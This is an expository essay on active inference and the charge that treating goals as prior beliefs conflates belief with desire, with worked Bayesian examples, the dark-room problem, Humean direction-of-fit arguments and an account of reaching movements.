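# Goals as prior beliefs in active inference, and whether this confuses belief with desire

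## Prediction, action, belief and desire: the background

Active inference is a theory of perception and action, due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An agent perceives by adjusting its predictions to fit its senses, and it acts by making its predictions come true. The theory represents goals as prior probabilities over observations, so what the agent wants to observe is what it expects to observe. Many philosophers of action hold that wanting and expecting are different states of mind and that nobody acts without both, so critics say the theory conflates belief and desire. Some defenders accept the merger, while others reply that the theory distinguishes the two under unusual names. The same question now arises for language models after reinforcement learning, since their output probabilities can be interpreted as predictions or as preferences.

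The idea that perception is a kind of inference comes from Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. The same sensory input can have different causes, so the perceiver has to infer the cause, and does so without noticing. Helmholtz called this "unconscious inference", and *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) traces the framework's origin to it. Predictive coding later described how the brain could carry out this inference. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) explain that higher areas of the cortex hold hypotheses about the activity to expect in lower areas, and the lower areas send back the difference between expected and actual activity, known as prediction error.

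The quantity that active inference minimises also traces back to Helmholtz, but through a separate line of work. He defined a "free energy" for physical systems, the energy available to do work such as moving a piston. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and his machine learning collaborators realised that approximate statistical inference could be treated as optimising a formally identical quantity. Friston then extended the treatment from perception to action.

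Writers often use three names for the resulting body of work interchangeably. Predictive processing is a theory of the brain, which says that the brain's basic function is to predict its input and reduce the error. Active inference is a theory of action, which says that agents act to bring their observations into line with their predictions. The free energy principle is a much wider claim about every system that maintains itself. As Yon and colleagues put it, any plausible biological system, "whether brain, bacterium or birch tree", behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* presents active inference as a corollary of the principle. Kenny disagrees, and derives a version of active inference that does not rely on it. The distinction matters for the dispute about desire because a mathematical truth that also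 applies to trees would not show that a person's goals are beliefs.

### A thirsty agent

Suppose an agent's body is either hydrated or dehydrated. The agent can't observe this hidden state, s, directly. It can only observe whether its mouth is moist or dry, which is the observation, o. The agent's generative model is its probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations. It consists of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each state before the observation, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

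Suppose the prior probability of dehydration is 0.2, and the mouth is dry 90% of the time in a dehydrated body and 10% of the time in a hydrated one. The total probability of a dry mouth is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of a state given an observation. If the mouth is dry, the posterior probability of dehydration is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

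In this literature, surprise is the negative log probability of an observation under a model, −ln p(o). Here, a dry mouth has a surprise of 1.35 and a moist mouth 0.30. Surprise in this sense need not be felt. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* uses the example of blood pressure. The reflex system that regulates it implicitly "expects" readings in a narrow range, and readings outside that range count as surprising whether or not the animal notices anything.

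Kenny observes that researchers in this field use "belief" interchangeably with "probability distribution", and *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* explicitly warns that the word need not refer to belief in the cognitive sense. So when these researchers call a goal a belief, they may mean only that it has the mathematical form of a probability distribution, which leaves open whether it also functions as a belief.

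With two hidden states anyone can compute the surprise by hand. A real agent would have to sum over an astronomical number of possible states to get p(o), and it cannot. It therefore keeps an approximate posterior, q(s), which is its current best guess about the hidden state, and uses that guess to compute the variational free energy:

```
F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]
```

Here E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by q, and p(o,s) is the prior times the likelihood, both of which the agent already has. To see how F relates to surprise, write p(o,s) as p(s|o) × p(o) and take the second factor out of the average:

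```
F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)
  = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)  ≥  −ln p(o)
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and is zero only when the distributions are the same. So F is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when the guess matches the true posterior. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms. An agent that keeps F low therefore keeps its surprise low without having to compute the surprise.

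Suppose the agent's mouth goes dry while its guess still equals its prior, which gives dehydration a probability of 0.2. F is then 1.86. The agent can lower F through perception, by revising its guess, and F reaches 1.35 when q(dehydrated) is 0.69. Further revision cannot lower F, because what remains is the surprise of the dry mouth itself. The agent can also lower F through action, by changing the observation. It drinks, its mouth becomes moist, and F falls to 0.30 once it has updated its guess again. In Kenny's account, the brain predicts the bodily sensations of the movement, and reflexes then contract the muscles to fulfil the prediction.

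*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) also lists learning, a slower remedy in which the agent changes the parameters of its generative model. An agent that looks several steps ahead also needs to score plans by the observations they are likely to bring, and most current models use another quantity, expected free energy, to do this.

### Precision

The definition of F does not determine which remedy the agent will use. The agent could conclude from its dry mouth that it is dehydrated and take no action. According to the theory, the choice depends on precision, which is the inverse variance of a prediction or signal and sets how much weight it gets.

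Suppose an agent predicts a hydration level of 10 on some scale, its senses register 4, and both the prediction and the sensory noise follow bell curves. The best estimate is the average of the two, each weighted by its precision. With equal precisions, the estimate is 7. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the signal, the estimate is 9.4, so the agent barely revises its prediction. If the signal is nine times as precise as the prediction, the estimate is 4.6.

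Weighting predictions and sensory evidence by their precision is ordinary good statistics. Yon and colleagues note that giving more weight to the senses suits an agent in a new environment, while giving more weight to predictions suits one whose senses are noisy or whose world is stable. Active inference also uses this weighting to explain action. If the prediction "I am hydrated" has very high precision, a dry mouth will not change it, and the error persists until the agent drinks. Yon and colleagues point out that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to the prediction leaves less for the evidence that could correct it.

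### The Humean theory and direction of fit

Active inference seems to contradict the Humean view of motivation, named after David Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions". In the version that Neil Sinhababu defends, action requires a desire and a belief about means to ends, and no other mental state. A thirsty agent drinks because it wants to relieve its thirst and believes that drinking will do so. The belief alone would not lead it to drink.

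Much of the modern discussion starts from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which opens with his 1963 paper on reasons and causes. Davidson argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, that person has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair the primary reason and holds that it causes the action. His argument for causation is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a thirsty guest may drink tea purely out of politeness. Pro attitudes include moral views, social conventions and passing whims as well as appetites. They are not simply judgements of worth, since a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing.

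Michael Smith's defence of the view, Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, is the other usual reference. Drawing on Davidson and Smith, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, reduce the Humean theory to these commitments:

- explaining an action done as a means to an end takes both a belief and a desire;
- desires do not reduce to beliefs;
- only desires have motivational force.

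The second of these is where active inference looks most exposed.

Desires are usually distinguished from beliefs by their direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The standard labels come from John Searle's book on intentionality. According to the *Review of Metaphysics* notice of *Intentionality* (1984), beliefs have a "mind-to-world" direction of fit, so a mismatch calls for revising the belief. Desires have a world-to-mind direction, so a mismatch calls for changing the world. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of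 course notes on Searle, tests for the belief-like direction by asking whether it makes sense to call the state true or false. By that test a prediction is on the side of belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likewise groups expecting with believing, and desiring with hoping and wishing.

Anscombe's version is normative because it concerns where the mistake lies. Smith later gave a descriptive version, based on what the states tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the agent has a perception with the content that not p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the agent to bring p about.

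Sobel and Copp think that neither version can define belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could say that a perception dislodges a belief only when the agent takes the perception to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular. They also describe a man who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and would keep that belief whatever appeared to him, and a football fan whose desire that her team win disappears as the team loses. The arithmetic case matters for active inference because the man's state resists all evidence and is still a belief. High precision therefore cannot by itself turn a prediction into a desire; it has to come with a disposition to act.

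The objections weaken direction of fit as a definition of belief and desire much more than they weaken the rough contrast between the two, which is all that most critics of active inference rely on.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report Smith's argument that a single state could not have both directions of fit, and include an objection to it. Somebody who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism. The belief and the want have different contents, so no single content has to fit the world and change it at once. This reply seems unavailable to a theory that has only predictions, because the same content then has to do both. A dry mouth contradicts the prediction of a moist mouth, and drinking fulfils that same prediction. Yon and colleagues similarly argue that a single state cannot register where a hand now rests and also stand for the wish to have it around a mug.

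Junker and colleagues also raise a caution for those who reject the Humean theory. Anti-Humeans can still agree that people sometimes change the world to suit their minds, and they hold that beliefs can move people to do it. But they must then explain when people revise a belief to fit the world and when they change the world to fit the belief. Active inference explains this in terms of precision.

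### The charge

In the thirsty agent's model, the prior of 0.2 is a forecast of how often the agent will be dehydrated. It is also why the agent drinks, because it makes a dry mouth improbable. If the agent moves to a desert, it learns, correctly, that it will be dehydrated 80% of the time. Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 swaps the two surprise values, giving 0.30 for a dry mouth and 1.35 for a moist one. The new prior is a better forecast, but using it to guide action harms the agent, which now lowers its surprise by staying thirsty.

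Decision theory avoids this by using two functions, one for how probable each outcome is and one for how good it is. News about the desert changes only the first. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences". Active-inference models avoid it too, but only by adding to the bare scheme either a prior that evidence cannot shift or a separate distribution over favoured observations. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret these additions.

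Prediction is the only basic state in active inference. On the view that Yon and colleagues describe and oppose, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. Every state in that explanation is an expectation, and if the rat has no other kind of state, it has no desires. This charge is simpler than any of the examples used to illustrate it, including the best-known one, the puzzle of why a surprise-minimising agent would ever leave a dark, predictable room.

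## The dark-room problem

In a dark, soundproof room the input to the eyes and ears hardly changes, so anyone inside can predict it almost perfectly. Most people would still be bored within hours and would find a few weeks there unbearable. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that predictive processing has trouble explaining why. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents act only to minimise their prediction error.
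2. Prediction error is lowest in a dark, silent room.
3. So agents should find such a room and stay there.
4. People and other animals don't.
5. So agents do not act only to minimise their prediction error.

Under simplifying assumptions, minimising surprise amounts to minimising a weighted sum of prediction errors, so writers on the problem switch between the two terms. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of the dark-room argument from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

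Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, thinks that the dark room stands for several different worries:

- why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't avoid stimulation altogether (the "negative problem");
- how such an agent could come to play, explore and exploit a windfall (the "positive problem");
- whether the theory still has any empirical content once its defenders have stretched it to cover all this (the "triviality problem").

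According to Sims, answering one worry tends to create another. A defender of the theory can say that the agent's model makes dark rooms surprising, but that doesn't explain play. If the defender then attributes play to evolved expectations, it becomes unclear what behaviour the theory rules out.

### Surprise depends on the model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston rejects the claim that error is lowest in a dark room, arguing that it is low there only for creatures that expect to be in one.

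His reply distinguishes two averages, in which S stands for sensory signals, not hidden states. H(S) is the entropy of the signals, which is their average surprise when each signal's probability is how often it occurs. H(S|m) is their average surprise when the probabilities come from the agent's model, m. The agent minimises H(S|m), rather than the H(S) that the dark room minimises.

Suppose a street presents four kinds of scene equally often, while a dark room presents only darkness. A person's model gives darkness a probability of 4% and each street scene 24%. A cave animal's model gives darkness 96% and each street scene 1%. The averages are then:

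| Place | H(S) | H(S given the person's model) | H(S given the cave animal's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| Street | 1.39 | 1.43 | 4.61 |

The first measure implies that everyone should prefer the room, while the second implies that the person should leave and the cave animal should stay. Friston points out that some animals are adapted to caves, so "dark-room agents" do exist, but people aren't among them. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) consider the problem settled by the distinction between the two measures and call it a misapprehension about the meaning of "surprise".

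This reply defeats the argument as stated, because a dark room no longer minimises error for every agent, but it works only while the agent's model stays fixed. Suppose the person's percentages come from 100 remembered observations, 4 of darkness and 24 of each scene, and that the person keeps counting. After 20 more observations of darkness, darkness is as probable as any one street scene, and after 21 the room is less surprising than the street. An agent locked in the room for that long would have no reason to leave once the door was opened.

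Friston says in the dialogue that agents do update their prior beliefs to minimise free energy, which makes this hard to avoid. He also says that some priors are implicit in the body. For example, the wavelengths the eye's receptors respond to amount to an assumption about ambient light, and sitting in the dark won't change them. Sims sees a difficulty with either kind of prior. If the brain represents an innate expectation in the ordinary way, prediction error ought to revise it. If the expectation is a fixed feature of the body, someone has to explain how it enters the brain's inferences.

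Sims suggests avoiding the problem by treating the body's own processes as inference too. Cyanobacteria have an internal clock that separates photosynthesis by day from nitrogen fixation by night. The clock's default rhythm acts as the prior. If the cell is photosynthesising when the clock is set to night, high phosphate levels act as the prediction error and reset the clock. The example shows how inference could happen without a brain. However, the clock's setting changes in response to evidence, and an agent will keep finding dark rooms surprising only if it has an expectation that evidence does not change.

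Thornton's objection in the dialogue is about where the model comes from. If agents may have any model at all, the dark room goes away, but "agents reduce surprise" becomes true by definition. If they have no substantive model and go by raw frequencies, the claim has content, and it implies that they will head for the nearest dark room. He illustrates the first half with four camera robots at a football ground, all of which minimise surprise and all of which see a pink blob:

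- One calculates probabilities from light and three-dimensional shapes, and crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view.
- One calculates them from the statistics of the image, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing.
- One finds untextured areas improbable, wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room.
- One knows about football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

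Clark and Friston reply that selection would narrow the choice, since only robots that behave suitably would survive or stay in use. Friston also claims that for any environment one model has the lowest free energy, so the principle specifies the best inhabitant. Clark doubts this because many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and he can't see what would make one of them optimal. Friston answers that one could rank them by their average surprise over time. But that ranks creatures that already have expectations, and Thornton wanted to know how they came to have them.

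Friston accepts the tautology and says it is deliberate. Dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, just as the creatures that survive natural selection are the fit ones. He distinguishes the truism that agents frequent the states they find unsurprising from the free energy principle, which he says explains how they do this: they have to infer the causes of their sensations. This may explain why animals perceive, but it doesn't explain why a particular animal expects sunlight.

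### Hunger and the Homeostatic Room

Many people's first reaction to the puzzle is that anyone in the room would get hungry, and defenders of the theory make the same point. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, a post on the Brains blog, stresses that the theory concerns average error over the long run. People don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run, so error in the room will eventually rise. Sims notes that the original argument counted signals from the eyes and ears but left out those from inside the body.

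The philosopher Colin Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) argues that purely predictive models have serious difficulty accounting for motivation, and that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Sun and Firestone quote his point that predicting hunger is different from being moved by it. Someone lying in the dark could predict the course of their hunger perfectly: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

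Likewise, once the thirsty agent that moved to the desert had learned to expect dehydration, its dry mouth gave it no reason to drink. The hunger reply works only if the agent keeps expecting to be fed and hydrated despite growing evidence that it isn't.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend active inference and accept that an animal may expect adequate glucose levels throughout a famine. Such an expectation is an optimistic prior, but whether it is still a belief is a separate question. We can assume for now that people have such priors about their bodies.

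Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, then add to the room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat that keeps the temperature comfortable, and whatever else the body needs. In this "Homeostatic Room", every bodily expectation is always met and nothing else happens. An agent whose expectations concern only its bodily states should find the room ideal, but Sun and Firestone think a person would be unlikely to stay.

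This is a guess about how people would behave, and some might well stay for a good while. But the argument requires only that some people would leave a room that met all their physical needs, which is hard to deny.

A defender can add more expectations, such as seeing friends or going for hikes, and the Brains post had already included loneliness. Sun and Firestone accept that such additions would get people out of the Homeostatic Room, but they object to how the theorist chooses them. If an ascetic leaves for a day of solitary meditation and someone else leaves for a feast, the theorist gives them different expectations. The only basis for assigning these is what each person wants, so the theorist is using desires to fill in the predictions that were supposed to replace them.

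### Exploration and the long run

Another reply is that leaving the room is worth the extra prediction error. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimises error over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, because what it learns lets it predict and control more later. It should therefore accept extra error now. Formally, the expected free energy of a plan includes a term that rewards observations likely to change the agent's beliefs. Seth and colleagues stress that this term follows from extending inference over future sequences of actions and did not have to be added separately.

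The exploration reply is in tension with what Friston says in the 2012 dialogue. He argues there that agents can minimise free energy from moment to moment, and that doing so also minimises its average over a lifetime. If that were always so, no agent would ever need to accept more error now for less later. Seth and colleagues have the stronger argument, because what an agent does now affects how low its error can go later. The exploration reply therefore adds something new to the 2012 position.

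Sun and Firestone ask whether minds are supposed to minimise expected free energy over a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. Suppose leaving the room adds ten units of surprise on the first day, and what the agent learns removes one unit on each later day. Leaving then lowers total surprise only if the agent looks more than ten days beyond the first. If the theorist can choose the horizon after seeing what the agent did, the theory fits either result. Seth and colleagues speak of "long temporal horizons" without saying how long.

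Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds the practical worry that survival problems are often urgent, so an answer that arrives in the long run doesn't help when a lion is approaching.

Even with a fixed horizon, some behaviour doesn't look like exploration. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love, where there is little left to learn, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime. The patient does learn something, but has little time left to use it. The information term rewards only observations that would change the agent's beliefs, so it shrinks as the agent gets to know its world. An agent with no other reason to go out would eventually lose this one.

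Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry "in the details". They describe such behaviour as rare and point to successes elsewhere, such as models that predict where people will move their eyes to gather information. Sun and Firestone reply that the dark-room problem is about precisely such things as art, adventure and helping strangers, and that a good model of eye movements doesn't explain them. This seems right as a reply to the claim that prediction explains the whole mind, but it doesn't count against the more modest claim that active inference explains a good deal of information-seeking.

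Sims reports a second way the theory can explain some varied behaviour, also from Schwartenbeck and colleagues. When an agent is unsure which states are best, or when several are about equally good, it will tend to visit many of them rather than settle in one. But "good" here means probable under the agent's prior beliefs, so the explanation again depends on what those beliefs are.

### Self-prediction, and Chomsky's reply to Skinner

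Friston's original reply was that people don't expect to occupy dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this reply, unlike the others, solves the problem as posed. An agent that predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" generates a prediction error if it lingers, and can correct the error by leaving. But they object that the same kind of reply would solve any problem.

They compare it with a dispute in 1959 between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, meaning that people do what has brought them rewards. Chomsky listed things that people do without any obvious reward, such as talking to themselves, playing music in private or, as children, imitating the noise of cars and aeroplanes. Skinner called these "self-reinforcement", meaning that people reward themselves by doing them. Chomsky replied that this is either false, because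 talking to oneself often isn't rewarding, or trivially true, because "rewarding" now covers whatever a person does.

Sun and Firestone think self-prediction faces the same dilemma. The theory may mean that people really do predict how long they will linger in rooms, which is probably false. Or it may count any tendency to leave as a prediction of leaving, in which case no behaviour could count against it. On that reading, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

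In an exchange that Sims discusses, Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be a very improbable state for her. A defender can say that she has a deeper expectation of having food and resources, which the ticket fulfils. She may have that expectation, but if she had torn up the ticket, the defender could have appealed instead to a deep expectation of living as she always had.

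Van de Cruys and colleagues respond to the charge of circularity by arguing that ordinary psychology is no less circular when it says that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. They also claim that their theory is testable, because once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else about its behaviour has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

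Both points have some merit. One can explain any action by inventing a desire for it, but in ordinary psychology there is usually other evidence of what a person wants to check the explanation against. Predictions could be held to the same standard. For example, a researcher could specify an animal's expectations from its physiology before looking at its behaviour, and the behaviour could then show the theory to be wrong. The Homeostatic Room allows this kind of test, because the theory implies that people will stay in the room if their fixed expectations concern only their bodies.

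This makes the first half of the dilemma more serious for active inference than the second. Psychologists can measure what people predict separately from what they do, for instance by asking them or offering them bets. People often predict things about themselves that they then work to prevent. So if "prediction" keeps its ordinary meaning, the theory isn't trivial, but it looks false for much behaviour. A defender can reply that the relevant predictions are unconscious and need not match what the person would say or bet on, but then needs a way to detect them other than through the behaviour they are meant to explain.

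Seth and colleagues instead argue that the free energy principle is a framework for generating hypotheses, not a hypothesis to test. Friston similarly compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself give the path of a planet. Sun and Firestone reply that reinforcement wasn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it accounts for everything people do could be false. Likewise, they argue, one can still ask which mental phenomena prediction helps to explain.

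Sims is more sympathetic and notes that natural selection also looks true by definition, though almost nobody denies that it describes a real causal process. Klein thinks the free energy principle may escape the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world, like a frictionless plane. He adds in a 2020 note that a theory can describe a phenomenon with great mathematical precision without identifying its mechanism. This matters for the dispute about desire because, even if someone can redescribe all motivated behaviour as error reduction, the brain may still produce it with states that work like desires.

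### The version that survives

One way out of the problem is to give up the claim that agents act only to minimise prediction error. In what Sims calls "mixed" predictive processing, some actions come from simpler processes that learn by trial and error which options bring reward, without any model of the world. Such an agent leaves the dark room because nothing in it is rewarding. This deals with all of Sims's worries, but it gives up on explaining perception and action by a single principle. Clark tries to keep both the simpler processes and the single principle by having a higher-level model control when those processes take over. Sims argues that minimising surprise is then once again the agent's only motive, so the original problem comes back.

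In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) study the problem with an agent-based model and propose that it arises mainly from an unstated assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. They associate this long-standing assumption with traditional computational theories of cognition.

The locked-in agent supports this diagnosis. It kept an accurate count of what it observed, and that accuracy made the room attractive. If it had kept expecting street scenes despite the evidence, it would have had a worse model and would have left. So an argument against active inference survives, but it applies more narrowly than its proponents usually suggest. It applies to an agent whose expectations are all forecasts that evidence can correct, and which acts only to make them come true. Once such an agent has learned to predict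 a room, it has no reason to leave except for whatever it could still learn outside.

Even a desire to learn may not be enough to get an agent out of a dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), which presents a design for an artificial agent, considers the case where the agent's preferences are just the predictions of its own world model. In the conventional formulation of active inference, the agent picks the actions with the lowest expected free energy, the quantity Seth and colleagues use to explain why people leave dark rooms. With these preferences, the agent would stay wherever it predicted the least surprise. The paper's remedy is to change a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions expected to improve its model.

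*FEPS* presents this as an easy fix, and for an engineer it is. Most active-inference models don't need it, because their designers give the agent preferences that are not forecasts. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that without preferences, the minimum of free energy is a good epistemic fit between agent and environment, whereas with preferences it also reflects what the agent values. The paper credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem "elegantly", but its explanation is that humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. This repeats the 2012 reply, and the solution still depends on the agent's preferences.

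The active-inference agents that researchers build generally have a fixed prior or a separate preference distribution that leads them to leave a dark room, so the dark-room problem doesn't show that they would stay in one. A critic can reasonably say that either one looks like a desire.

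## Goals as expectations that resist evidence

An optimistic prior is an agent's expectation of a favourable state, held in its generative model with enough precision to resist contrary evidence. Junker and colleagues give the examples of a full stomach, stable blood sugar and a body temperature of about 37°C. They add that the agent has to expect surroundings in which it can meet its needs, and keep expecting them even in a cold place with no food. Its picture of the world is then often wrong, and on this account the resulting errors make it look for food and warmth.

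Whether such a prior is a belief depends partly on how it produces action. The most detailed account concerns simple bodily movements.

### Reaching for a cup

Suppose someone's hand is resting on a table and they are about to reach for a cup. According to active inference, their brain predicts what the reach will feel like, including the proprioceptive signals, which the muscles and joints send about the body's position and motion. *Reflections on agranular architecture* and *Predictions not commands* both treat the motor cortex's messages to the spinal cord as predictions of these signals. The spinal cord compares the predicted signals with the actual ones, and the difference activates neurons that contract the muscle, which removes the difference. *Predictions not commands* says that proprioceptive predictions should be "fulfilled", not "corrected".

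But the hand hasn't moved yet, and the brain has good evidence of this. If the brain gave that evidence its usual weight, it would revise the prediction, and the reflexes would have no error left to remove. So it has to discount the evidence, a process called sensory attenuation. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the claim that movement requires attenuation as unique to active inference. Other theories of motor control also give attenuation an important role, but they explain it differently.

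Let the hand start at 0 cm and the cup stand at 10 cm. The prior is "hand at 10 cm" and the sensory evidence is "hand at 0 cm". As in the hydration example, the estimate is their precision-weighted average:

```
prior precision 9, sensory precision 1:  (9 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 9 cm
prior precision 1, sensory precision 9:  (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 1 cm
```

In the first case the brain predicts the sensations of a hand at 9 cm, so the reflexes have a large error to remove. In the second it has mostly accepted that the hand is still on the table.

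Suppose the agent uses each estimate as its next prior, and the reflexes close half of the gap between the hand and the estimate at each step. In the first case the hand stops at about 8.2 cm, short of the cup. In the second it stops at about half a centimetre, so the agent has effectively dropped the prediction. Even when the prior is nine times as precise as the senses, updating shifts the goal towards the hand's current position while the agent is acting on it. To reach the cup, the agent has to protect the goal from the evidence by keeping the prior at 10 cm until the hand arrives.

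Experimental evidence suggests that people discount sensations during their own movements. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, discusses a task in which people try to reproduce a force they have felt. They press too hard with their own finger, but not when they use a joystick to control a robot that presses for them. According to active inference, this happens because people give less weight to what they feel while they are moving, so they press harder before they are confident that they have matched the force.

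A rival explanation is that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the resulting sensation, and that well-predicted sensations feel weaker. But Wiese reports that people who are moving also feel an experimenter's touch less strongly, which a copy of their own motor command could not predict. This supports the idea that the brain gives the senses less weight during movement. It doesn't show that the state starting the movement is a belief, because the brain could issue an ordinary command and lower the weight of the senses at the same time.

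A simulation of the same task suggests that holding a prediction with high precision is not enough for normal action. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* models an agent that fails to discount its sensory evidence and compensates by giving its prior beliefs more precision. The agent falsely infers that an outside force is pushing against it. Wiese explains that the sensory error is still precise, so it still needs an explanation, and an opposing force provides one. On this account, a healthy agent has to both hold on to its prediction and discount the evidence against it.

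Wiese concludes that action depends on a useful falsehood. Before a movement, the brain treats the body's signals as less reliable than they are. Wiese leaves open whether the prediction "my hand is at the cup" is also a falsehood. The movement will make it true, and someone with an unfulfilled desire for hot tea is not mistaken about whether they are drinking tea. But the same kind of state can arise from perceiving a hand at a cup, so it lacks the one-way direction of fit of an ordinary desire.

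A later description makes the prediction look more like a desire. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) treat reflexes as feedback loops and proprioceptive predictions as their set points. A set point is a target, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 degrees isn't wrong about the room's temperature.

Some philosophers who accept predictive processing reject this account of movement altogether. In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance raises several problems for it and proposes that action prevents prediction errors from arising, whereas the standard account says that action removes existing errors.

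### The case for a single kind of state

Andy Clark's *Beyond Desire?* (2020) extends the account of reaching to desires in general. As Junker and colleagues summarise it, Clark treats a desire as a counterfactual prediction, a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. Such a prediction represents the result of the action, like a belief, and is ready to bring that result about, like a desire. Desires differ from one another in the form and timescale of their predictions, and precision determines how strongly they motivate. For example, wanting a glass of water is a prediction about the next few seconds, while wanting to become a doctor would be a more abstract prediction covering years.

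Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that goals vary in how far they resist evidence, and that an expectation can therefore change its direction of fit. They call this a "constant negotiation". The agent's confidence that it can reach the expected state through its own actions determines the outcome. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then discovers that she isn't very good at maths. Her expectation starts out as a goal but becomes belief-like when she lowers it to match her results.

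They also describe how an expectation gains the precision that makes it a goal:

- Some expectations about the body are precise from birth.
- Repeating an action makes the expectation of doing it more precise, as with habits.
- People take on expectations from their parents and peers.
- Doing better than expected at reducing error makes it easier to adopt a goal.

This is an advantage over theories that begin with a fixed list of human motives, such as status and autonomy, without explaining where they come from. It also allows for people who reorder their goals. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily become more precise than the expectation of being fed.

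Van de Cruys and colleagues offer some evidence that confident expectations can bring about what they predict. People who confidently expect a placebo to relieve pain do get relief. The effects reach the spinal cord, and their size changes when experimenters manipulate people's confidence. People with clinical depression seem to be both more realistic and less motivated. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite William James's observation that evidence for a belief may become available only after someone adopts it. For instance, a person who is sure that they can't learn to swim may never get into the water and find out.

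The evidence shows that confidence affects what people feel and do. This is compatible with the Humean theory, since people often give up when they stop believing that an action will work. The placebo results show more than this, because the expectation relieves pain without any intermediate action that the patient chooses. But they concern only pain, and it would take further argument to show that wanting to be a doctor is the same kind of state as the patient's expectation.

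The example of the child also supports the merger less than it seems to. A Humean would say that she believed she was good at maths and also wanted to be. Her results change the belief but may leave the desire untouched, which would explain why she is disappointed and why she might start to practise. If she had only one expectation, and it fell to match her results, she would have nothing left to be disappointed about. A defender of the merger can use Clark's timescales to reply that the child can stop expecting to be good at maths now and still expect to be good at it next year. That explains the child who practises, but not a child who concludes that she will never be good at maths and minds very much.

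Adults can also strongly want an outcome they think is unlikely. A rescue team that puts the chance of finding a climber alive at 2% may search as hard as one that puts it at 50%. Decision theory represents this easily because it treats probability and value separately. But if an expectation motivates agents less when they are less confident of fulfilling it, the first team should make much less effort. A defender of this view can reply that the team is confident about something else, such as that it will search until dark. The defender then needs to explain why the team expects that of itself, and the obvious explanation is how much it wants to find the climber.

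### Contaminated water

Sun and Firestone point out that a thirsty agent could often stop expecting to drink more easily than it could find water. The optimistic prior avoids this problem by making the expectation resist revision. In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Colin Klein argues that this solution creates a new problem. He builds on David Lewis's view that values and credences can vary independently.

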